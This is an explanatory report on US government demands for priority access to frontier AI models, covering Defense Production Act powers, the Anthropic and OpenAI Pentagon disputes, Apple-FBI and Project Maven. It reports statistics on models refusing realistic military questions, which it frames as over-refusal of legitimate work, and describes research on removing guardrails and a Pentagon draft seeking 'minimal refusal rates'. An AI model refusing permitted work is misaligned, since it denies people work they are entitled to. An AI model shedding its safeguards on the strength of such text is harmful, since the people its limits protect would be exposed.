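# Government and Military Demands for Priority Access to AI

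## What governments mean by priority access to AI

Priority access to AI is the favoured treatment that governments, above all the United States government, seek from the companies that make frontier models. This is the industry's term for general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. The companies that develop them are private firms with paying customers, limited computing power and published rules about what customers may do. A government that wants a frontier model for war, intelligence or cyber defence usually has to get it from one of these companies.

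Most demands for priority access come from three American bodies. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) buys AI for the armed forces and negotiates the contracts. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, collects foreign communications and helps defend classified networks. The White House sets policy for both through executive orders and memoranda. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft own many of the data centres where the models run, and defence contractors such as Palantir write the software that military staff use to work with the models. Google both trains models and runs a cloud service.

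Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland in 2026, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, "access" might mean using a model through a company-controlled service, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing. "Priority" is even vaguer and covers four demands, each of which a developer can grant or refuse separately.

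### The four demands

A customer with queue priority has its orders or requests served before other customers'. In American law, the Defense Production Act of 1950 requires suppliers, with limited exceptions, to accept rated orders and fill them before unrated ones. A looser form of queue priority came up in April 2026 over Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to take on more Mythos users without hurting the government's own use, according to a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by The Edge Singapore, that cited unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). When capacity is short, queue priority means the developer must serve other customers more slowly or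 turn some away.

Pre-release access means that the government uses a model before other customers receive it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary version. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model", one that the NSA finds to have advanced cyber capabilities, before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it ahead of wider release. Taking part can delay a release, and the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their schedules should allow for the 30 days. Early access also puts trade secrets at some risk, since outsiders handle a product that competitors have not yet seen. The order provides for confidentiality and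 intellectual-property protection, but *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, still advises weighing that risk before taking part.

Unrestricted use means use limited only by the law, not by the developer's own rules. The Pentagon calls this "all lawful purposes". Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought these terms in contract talks with Anthropic early in 2026. Anthropic held out for exceptions covering mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that Anthropic's chief executive should not have "sole decision-making over what we do". A developer that accepts this demand gives up a public commitment and loses some of the trust of employees and customers who took it seriously, though it doesn't have to set aside chips or delay a release.

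Control over other customers means that a government has a say in which other organisations may use a model. In the Mythos case, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit roughly 70 more companies and organisations. The June order is milder and more cooperative, as developers who join the programme work with the government to select the trusted partners. A developer that agrees to such control may lose sales, and its remaining customers learn that their access depends on a government that is not party to their contract.

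In practice, these demands do not always go together. In April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that such exceptions arise when other agencies do not want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

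### How a model reaches a military user

A model is a large file of numerical settings. To run it, someone must load it onto specialised chips in a data centre, which receive users' requests and send back answers. Whoever runs those machines is in the best position to read the requests, replace the model or block an answer, so how the model is delivered matters as much as what the contract says.

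The Pentagon sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the data they are allowed to hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which oversees the scheme, lists four levels in its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*. Level 2 covers information cleared for public release, and Level 4 covers controlled but unclassified information. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. A security rule reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V-259887* (2025) requires Level 6 data to stay in dedicated cloud infrastructure inside facilities approved for classified work.

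Level 7 is not on the list in the Department of Defense's *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), which stops at 6. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon still uses the term, and on 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Levels 6 and 7. DISA authorises particular cloud services, not the companies behind them, so a developer cannot use its public service for secret data. It must get a service of its own authorised or offer its AI through someone else's authorised service.

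OpenAI chose to keep running its own model. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work in which the company operates the safety software around the model. This software includes classifiers, programs that screen inputs and outputs, which OpenAI can update. Staff with security clearances also stay involved. By OpenAI's own account, then, the developer can see enough to check for breaches of its limits, change the system, and stop a request. But a developer that runs its own service still needs a suitable cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, citing the New York Times, noted that OpenAI was not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses when the parties reached the deal in February 2026.

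A developer that lets a cloud provider host its model on government systems gives up most of its ability to monitor or change it. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's litigation. Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, declared in March 2026 that the company's staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to modify or disable Claude, cannot read what military users type, and can supply updates only if both the government and the cloud provider approve. The provider was Amazon, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, because the Pentagon was arguing that it might sabotage operations through a future update. But at a hearing, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter Claude once it is on government systems. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*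 reports that the government also conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude without consent, though it said an audit was under way.

The remaining route is through a contractor's product. The military user works in the contractor's software, so another firm stands between developer and user. Breaking Defense reported that Claude was already on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit before the eight companies signed. The routes can overlap, and Claude's case appears to have combined a contractor's product with a cloud provider's machines. If so, Ramasamy's account would apply there too. The developer cannot watch the model in use or intervene, but it can still shape the model before delivery, write limits into its contracts and decline to supply the next version.

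In June 2026 the White House made that loss of control a policy goal. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Hosting by a cloud provider already comes close to meeting this requirement. A service run by the developer fits less easily, because a classifier that blocks a request would count as preventing use if the memorandum is read literally. Interruptions also do not come only from developers. According to Defense One, parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5, a later version of the model, during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration itself.

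### Why capacity is scarce

Serving capacity is the computing power a developer has for answering customers' requests. Each answer occupies chips, and larger models and longer tasks occupy them for longer, so a given stock of chips can serve only a limited number of people at an acceptable speed. Training new models requires the same kinds of chips, so a developer that uses more of them to serve customers may have fewer for training.

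Spending more money relieves the shortage of computing capacity only slowly. In April 2026, White House adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new supply deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to come online.

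It is uncertain how much of this capacity the military needs. In its May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department said that over 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, and had generated "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. That is fewer than 80 prompts per person, which is light use. But they had also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents (models that carry out a task over many steps), each of which can use far more computing power than a single prompt.

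Classified data needs dedicated machines, which cannot readily take commercial traffic when military demand is low. Priority on a classified network is therefore more likely to mean getting scarce chips installed there first than going ahead of other users request by request, as it does on a shared service. NSPM-11 also called for a plan, due within 90 days, to give national security agencies adequate computing, including new high-security facilities. If the government builds them, it will depend less on the computing developers can spare, though it will still need their models.

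### Usage policies and refusals

A usage policy is the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models, enforced through the contract. If the developer learns that a customer has broken the rules, it can object, go to court or end the service. On a network where the developer cannot see the requests, it may never find out, so compliance with a ban depends mostly on the customer's good faith, lawyers and auditors.

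Developers train their models to refuse certain kinds of request, and a model keeps this behaviour on any network where it is installed, even if no one monitors its use. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A model generally cannot determine who is giving an order or whether the order is lawful, so it may refuse a legitimate question about explosives and answer an innocent-looking one that serves a forbidden purpose. Classifiers are separate from the model, and whoever operates the system can change them without retraining anything.

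*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as realistic and common in military work. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered 66.7% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5%. The veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so these figures are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary staff work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops models for the military. Some of Anthropic's models also returned blank answers, 12.8% of the time for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers attributed these to guardrails outside the model, which they thought a military deployment could remove fairly easily.

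OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5%, yet OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in its contract and Anthropic would not. The tests used public versions of the models, and military customers may receive different ones. Even so, a developer that accepts a more permissive contract can evidently have a model that refuses more often.

A military customer that wants unrestricted use therefore has to ask for both permission and a model that complies. The Pentagon seems to have asked OpenAI for both. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published a contract document, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that described models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the wording.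 A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement, and the Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon blacked out the corresponding passage in the version signed on 27 February before releasing it, so it is unclear what OpenAI agreed to on refusals.

### Which demand each dispute concerned

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic between January and March 2026 was about unrestricted use. The same demand led to the lawsuits over Anthropic's exclusion. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld one designation in September and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. OpenAI and others responded to the demand by signing contracts written largely in the Pentagon's terms. The Mythos dispute of April to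 July 2026 was mainly about control over other customers, with queue priority as one of the reported reasons. The June executive order covers pre-release access and, through the choice of trusted partners, control over other customers. The Defense Production Act was written for queue priority, and how far it reaches beyond that is a legal question.

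## The Defense Production Act and how it puts military orders first

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that the president could direct civilian industry to produce military supplies. The original law contained seven sets of powers. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress renewed only three of them in 1953. The others lapsed, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages.

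The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the surviving powers, which are in Titles I, III and VII. Title I lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them first. Title III lets the government pay for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the definitions and lets the government demand information from companies. Its definition of "national defense" covers not only the armed forces but also energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. An order for a model that finds software flaws in the power grid would probably qualify as easily as an order for one that helps plan military operations.

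Title I contains two powers, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). The priorities power puts defence orders ahead of a supplier's other orders, and agencies use it routinely, including for software and IT services. The allocations power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government has barely used it since the Korean War.

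### How a rated order works

The president has delegated the priorities power over most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department. Commerce's rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations as the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (15 CFR Part 700, 2016). Commerce allows the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration to place rated orders for approved programmes. The Pentagon therefore doesn't need a new presidential decision for each purchase.

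A rated order must include a priority rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" is not enough), a signature, and a statement that the order is certified for national defence use and that the supplier must follow the rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) reproduces this statement. The rating is DO or DX followed by a symbol for the programme, such as A1 for aircraft. DX is for the most urgent programmes, which the defense secretary or the deputy secretary selects. A DX order outranks a DO order, and both outrank unrated orders. Orders with the same letters have equal rank.

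Under the 2016 edition of the rules, the supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. An order for emergency preparedness can require an answer within 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or within 6 if it has already occurred. Commerce amended several sections of the rules in July 2024, so a supplier would need to check the current text for exact periods.

A supplier must normally accept a rated order, and it may not charge more or set different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. But it must refuse a delivery date it can't meet, or one that would delay a rated order of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted. In either case, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It may not refuse because of a conflict with a lower-ranked order.

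The rules also list cases where a supplier may refuse if it wishes. These matter most for AI:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the supplier does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.
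- Filling the order would break another Commerce rule or order issued under the Act or a related law.

The supplier can't use these exceptions to discriminate among customers, and Commerce can direct it to accept anyway.

A supplier that accepts a rated order must place rated orders of its own for the parts and services it needs to fill it, and its suppliers must do the same. Without this rule, a factory could put a Pentagon order first but still have to wait behind commercial buyers for a component. Small purchases are exempt if the goods will arrive in time without a rating.

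Willfully violating Title I is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. The prospect of prosecution would matter more to a frontier developer than the fine, which is trivial for a company of that size.

Section 707 of the Act also protects suppliers from liability for damages that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this protection to an aircraft maker that had delivered airliners late because of military demand in the Vietnam War, even though officials had often relied on informal requests. An AI developer that slowed its commercial service to fill a rated order would have a strong defence against customers who sued over the delay.

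### A worked example

Suppose a factory can make at most 100 radios a week. It has promised 300 to a commercial customer by the end of week 3, which would take all of its output until then. At the start of week 1, the Army places a DO order for 200 radios, also due by the end of week 3. The factory must accept the order. It will deliver the Army's 200 radios on time, along with 100 of the commercial customer's, and the commercial customer will get the other 200 by the end of week 5.

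That afternoon the Navy places a DX order for 150 radios, due by the end of week 2. The factory must accept this order too, since it can make 200 radios by then and the Navy's order outranks the Army's. It makes the Navy's radios first, which takes a week and a half. By the end of week 3 it has made only 150 of the Army's 200 radios, and it finishes the last 50 midway through week 4. It finishes the commercial customer's 300 radios last, midway through week 7, which is three and a half weeks late.

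Ratings change the schedule only when dates conflict. If the Navy had wanted its radios by the end of week 6, the factory could have supplied the Army on time. If the Navy had placed a DO order for 200 radios due by the end of week 3, the factory would have had to refuse that date, because meeting it would delay the Army's order, which had equal rank. It would have offered the Navy the end of week 4 instead.

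### What presidents have used the Act for

During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminium, copper and other critical materials between military and civilian production. No later administration has tried to allocate existing goods on that scale.

Most of the well-known uses since then have determined who gets existing products first. In 2001 the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used the Act to keep energy suppliers selling to California's utilities, according to the Associated Press. Gas suppliers had been reluctant to sell to Pacific Gas and Electric because they doubted it could pay, so the orders compelled sales as well as setting the order of delivery. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the government gave priority to contracts for food, bottled water, manufactured housing and the repair of electrical systems. During the infant formula shortage of 2022,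 President Biden used the Act to speed production by giving formula makers priority for ingredients.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act to put vaccine contracts ahead of other orders and to give financial incentives to makers of medical supplies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress provided $10 billion for use under the Act in 2021.

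More recent uses of the Act rely heavily on funding. In October 2026 President Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel output, though experts interviewed for CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* doubted this would lower prices. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal year 2027, more than twice the $13.1 billion or more that Congress had appropriated since 2020. In 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earths mining company. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

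The government has used the Act on AI developers only to demand information. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used Title VII to require companies to report on their training of the most powerful models, the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and who held the models' weights (their numerical settings). The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January that the requirement was about to take effect. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025.

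Developers had to file those reports, but they did not have to supply anything else or change a model. Rozenshtein thinks the precedent makes it harder to argue that AI lies outside the Act altogether, though it doesn't settle what the government may order under Title I. Republicans had criticised even the reporting duty as overreach. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026 but, according to Lawfare, had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week, so the courts did not test the arguments about Title I.

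### Ordering an existing model first

The government's case is strongest when it wants the same service that other customers buy, only sooner. Rozenshtein considers the authority to demand this well established. A company could hardly claim that it doesn't perform a service it already sells to the public.

A rated order for a model would differ from one for radios because the Pentagon would have to specify a quantity and a delivery date for a continuous service, for example enough capacity to process a stated number of requests per minute from 1 March. If the developer rented its chips from a cloud provider, it would pass the rating on to the provider, which might have to delay other customers' work to supply the computing power. Agencies can't use a rating to buy more than they need or to get it sooner than they need it, which limits their ability to reserve a large block of chips as a precaution.

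Pre-release access is a harder case. Before launching a model, a developer could argue that it does not yet supply the item, or that it made the model only for its own use. Either argument fits the regulation's exceptions quite well. The government could answer that a new version of Claude is an upgrade to a service Anthropic already sells. If that failed, Commerce could direct the company to accept the order. A court would then have to decide whether the statute lets the government compel a company to sell something it has not put on the market.

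### Ordering a model without the seller's terms

Usage policies raise a different problem, because the government may want the same model under a different contract. The government would argue that removing a restriction, such as the ban on autonomous weapons, doesn't change the product, because the model's weights and capabilities stay the same. Anthropic would argue that its restrictions are part of the service, and that Claude without them is a different product, which it doesn't offer to anyone.

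The exception for regularly established terms helps a developer that imposes the same restriction on every customer, because a buyer who rejects the restriction is refusing the developer's usual terms. The government could reply that "terms of sale or payment" means matters such as price, credit and delivery, not what a buyer does with the product afterwards. That reading is plausible for radios but less so for software, which sellers commonly license for particular uses. A developer that had already waived its restrictions for some customers would have a weaker case, since its terms would look less regular and it would be treating the Pentagon worse than a comparable buyer.

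Even if the exception applies, Commerce can override it. The nearest precedent is the California gas orders, which forced sellers to deal with a buyer whose credit they distrusted. But those sellers objected to the risk of not being paid, and the gas was the same for every buyer. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told the Associated Press that nobody had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe.

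The government's better argument rests on the allocations power. The statute lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, which could include requiring the developer to drop its restrictions. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favours the government, though he cites the view of Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, that neither side's case is "a slam dunk".

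The developer's best argument rests on the Commerce Department's rules for allocation, which the department expanded in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The rules reserve allocation for cases where priorities cannot secure enough supply for national defence, or where using priorities would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. A dispute over permitted uses is not a shortage, since the developer may have ample capacity and object only to the purpose. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, a supplier also may not charge higher prices for an allocation order or set terms that differ from those for its other orders. This protects the government from worse treatment but does not clearly entitle it to better terms than other customers get.

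Commerce wrote these limits and could rewrite them, so they protect a developer less than a limit in the statute would. If Commerce did rewrite them, a court would have to decide whether Congress meant "conditions" to cover a seller's ethical restrictions. The major questions doctrine would favour the developer, because under it courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The government would respond that Congress made it very clear that it wanted the president to direct industry, since that is the whole purpose of the Act.

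The government could also use allocation to control what other customers get. Commerce's rules allow orders that reserve a company's capacity for future rated orders, and orders that cap how much of a scarce item or service particular users may have. In principle, Commerce could use these powers to limit who gets a frontier model. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without a significant dislocation of the market. Whether access to a model counts as a "material" or a service is also untested.

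### Ordering a retrained model

The government's legal case is weakest when it wants a model retrained to refuse fewer requests. Such an order resembles one for a new product, which the regulation lets a supplier reject unless Commerce directs otherwise.

The government does have a textual argument, because the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and officials could describe retraining as development work. Agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can use the Act to make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein discusses, replies that if Congress had intended to grant this power, it should have said so plainly.

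Apple's dispute with the FBI over locked iPhones in 2015 and 2016 is the closest analogy to using the Defense Production Act to make a company override a feature of its own product. The FBI wanted courts to make Apple help it get past the phones' security, in one case by writing new software. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, concluding that the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which helps courts carry out powers they already have. The Defense Production Act grants a power to compel production directly, so the government would start with a stronger legal basis than the FBI had. But it would still be asking a company to build something that defeats a feature the company deliberately included.

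Free speech is another possible defence. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, forced retraining might compel a developer to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some decisions about what an algorithm displays are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far the principle extends. Training a model for a classified network, where the public never sees its answers, seems less like speech than moderating a social media site does.

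It can also be hard to distinguish an existing model from a new one. A developer that already sells government agencies a version trained to refuse less often could not easily claim that such a model is an item it does not supply. If the refusals come from a classifier, the government could describe its demand as a change of settings, and the dispute would again be about whether the developer's safeguards are part of what it sells.

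### The limits set by the steel seizure case

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened to interrupt supplies for the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

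The Defense Production Act was already in force and still included a power to take property. Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not used that power and called its procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. The court would not let the president bypass the Act's conditions by appealing to his general powers as commander in chief. Congress let the power to take property lapse the following year.

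*Youngstown* is most useful to an AI developer if the Act does not cover what the government demands. If a court decided, for example, that Title I does not cover forced retraining, the case would make it very difficult for the president to order it anyway by arguing that the country is at war or that the model is vital to its defence. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have followed, adds that the president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

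But Jackson also wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does. Congress has authorised ordinary rated orders for model access, so *Youngstown* gives a developer little help against one. Whether the case helps against an order to drop a usage policy depends on the disputed meaning of the allocations power. Bullock expected a company facing a formal order to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, because disobedience risks criminal charges. Many companies would prefer to negotiate, so the government can benefit from the dispute without winning it.

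### Whether the Act is still in force

Congress has always given most of the Act an expiry date. After a lapse in October and November 2025, Congress revived the Act until 30 January 2026, and a defence bill then extended it to 30 September. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) confirms that Trump signed H.R. 6500, a temporary funding law, on 2 September 2026. Section 2004 of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026 and makes no other change to the Act.

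The Act is in force at the start of December 2026, but Title I and most of its other provisions will expire after 11 December unless Congress extends them again. General government funding runs out on the same date. At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) described another round of temporary extensions as one of the likely outcomes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that would survive a lapse, including the protection from liability. Commerce's rules also draw on the Selective Service Act, which separately lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces. That statute covers "articles or materials" made in a plant, mine or other facility, so it would be a doubtful basis for demanding access to a model that runs as an online service.

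Congress has not amended the Act for AI. The main proposal to revise it, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend it to September 2031 and create a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defence. The bill contains no rule on usage policies or retraining. A provision that could matter more to developers would let the president use the priorities power only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Routine military purchases of AI would then get priority only if they were connected to one of these. The restriction might be modest in practice, since the United States usually has dozens of declared national emergencies in effect at once.

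The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had warned in February that using the Act against Anthropic would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The committee voted unanimously seven weeks later, so the threat had not broken that consensus, at least in the House.

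## Companies' limits on military use, 2016 to 2025

Courts have not yet decided whether the government can make an AI developer change its product. The fullest arguments on the question date from 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple weaken the security of an iPhone. Apple was resisting law enforcement, not the military, but AI developers later gave the Pentagon similar reasons for refusing.

### Apple and the FBI

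In December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The FBI had a warrant to search the iPhone of a suspect, Syed Rizwan Farook, but couldn't unlock it. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it made the user wait between attempts. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge granted the government an order against Apple without hearing from the company first.

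The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to help the FBI in three ways, most likely by supplying new software:

- bypass or disable the auto-erase function;
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through a cable or a wireless connection;
- remove any delay between attempts that the phone's software added.

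A computer could then keep guessing until it found the passcode. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities. The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone runs only software with Apple's electronic signature. The judge tried to keep the order narrow, so the software would work only on Farook's phone and Apple could load it at its own premises. The company had five business days to object that the task was unreasonably burdensome.

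Both sides based their arguments on a 1977 Supreme Court case, *United States v. New York Telephone*, in which the government made a phone company help it record the numbers a suspect dialled. Under that case, a judge considers how closely the company is connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it, and whether its help is necessary.

Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). That is a small job for a company of Apple's size. The US Department of Justice (2016) argued that Apple had largely created even this "modest burden" itself by choosing to sell a nearly warrant-proof phone.

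Apple's stronger argument concerned what would happen once the software existed. In its last brief before the hearing, Apple (2016) said that adapting the software to another phone of the same model would probably take only minutes. It also argued that criminals might steal the software and that other police forces would ask for it. James Comey, the FBI's director, had already told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases.

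The Justice Department replied that courts had made companies write code before, and cited a 1980 case about tracing phone calls. Apple answered that the "programming" in that case was a technician using a teletypewriter, and that the phone company already traced calls for its own purposes. Apple had never built a tool to defeat its own security and found the idea offensive. This mattered legally because the Supreme Court had noted that the phone company in a 1977 case did not find the FBI's request offensive.

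Apple also argued that the order would compel speech, because programmers make choices when they write code and lower courts had treated code as speech. Apple said it had taken a public position on privacy when it designed its operating system, so the order would force it to write code expressing the government's position instead. It would then have to sign the code, and it regarded signing as an endorsement.

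The government answered that it wanted to compel conduct, with only an incidental effect on speech, and that Apple could express whatever it liked as long as the software worked. It also said the code would have no audience. Apple replied that the Supreme Court had protected the display of an upside-down flag in 1974 without evidence that any member of the public had seen it. An AI developer could make the same argument about a model on a classified network. But the comparison with the flag is weak, because people hang flags to be seen, and nobody would have read the code on Farook's phone for its message.

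The judge never ruled on these arguments. She had scheduled a hearing for 22 March, but on 20 March an outside vendor showed FBI leaders a way into the phone. On 28 March, the US Department of Justice's *Government’s Status Report* (2016) told the court that investigators had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. The court's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled the original order and denied both sides' motions as moot. That left the New York magistrate's refusal of a similar request, which arose from a drug investigation, according to JURIST's *DOJ drops case against Apple after unlocking iPhone* (2016). The Justice Department had argued that this refusal had no value as precedent in California.

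Apple had also disputed that its help was necessary, and later evidence partly supports Apple's position. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that the FBI had no way into the phone when it went to court. But the head of one FBI technical unit had begun asking vendors for help only days earlier, and he knew that one of them was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution. According to him, the head of another unit was "definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could not continue. Officials who want a precedent may have little reason to look hard for another supplier.

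### Google and Project Maven

Google agreed to work for the military, and its own staff objected. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work founded Project Maven with a memo in April 2017. The US Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) said the Pentagon had to move much faster on AI. American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. According to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*, Maven's first task was to help the analysts by developing computer-vision software, which identifies objects in images.

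The US Department of Defense said the project would begin with 38 classes of objects that it needed to detect, especially in the fight against the Islamic State. Military Embedded Systems reported that Colonel Drew Cukor, one of the project's leaders, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said the technology was already in use against the Islamic State and popular with military intelligence staff.

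The software flagged objects for a person to examine and did not fire weapons. But an analyst who finds a vehicle in drone footage may be helping someone else decide whether to strike it. The Associated Press (2018) described Google's part as interpreting video and improving the targeting of drone strikes. Google's defenders and critics could truthfully describe the same product as an image-recognition tool and as part of a weapons system, respectively.

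Google signed its contract in September 2017. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes it as part of a push by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to sell its services to the government. When employees learned the details, more than 3,000 signed a letter of protest and about 12 resigned, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). They wanted Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against using Google's technology in war.

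On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She said the backlash had been bad for the company. The employees had only partly won, since Google would still complete the contracted work.

Pichai published AI principles six days later. Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violated international law and human rights. Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

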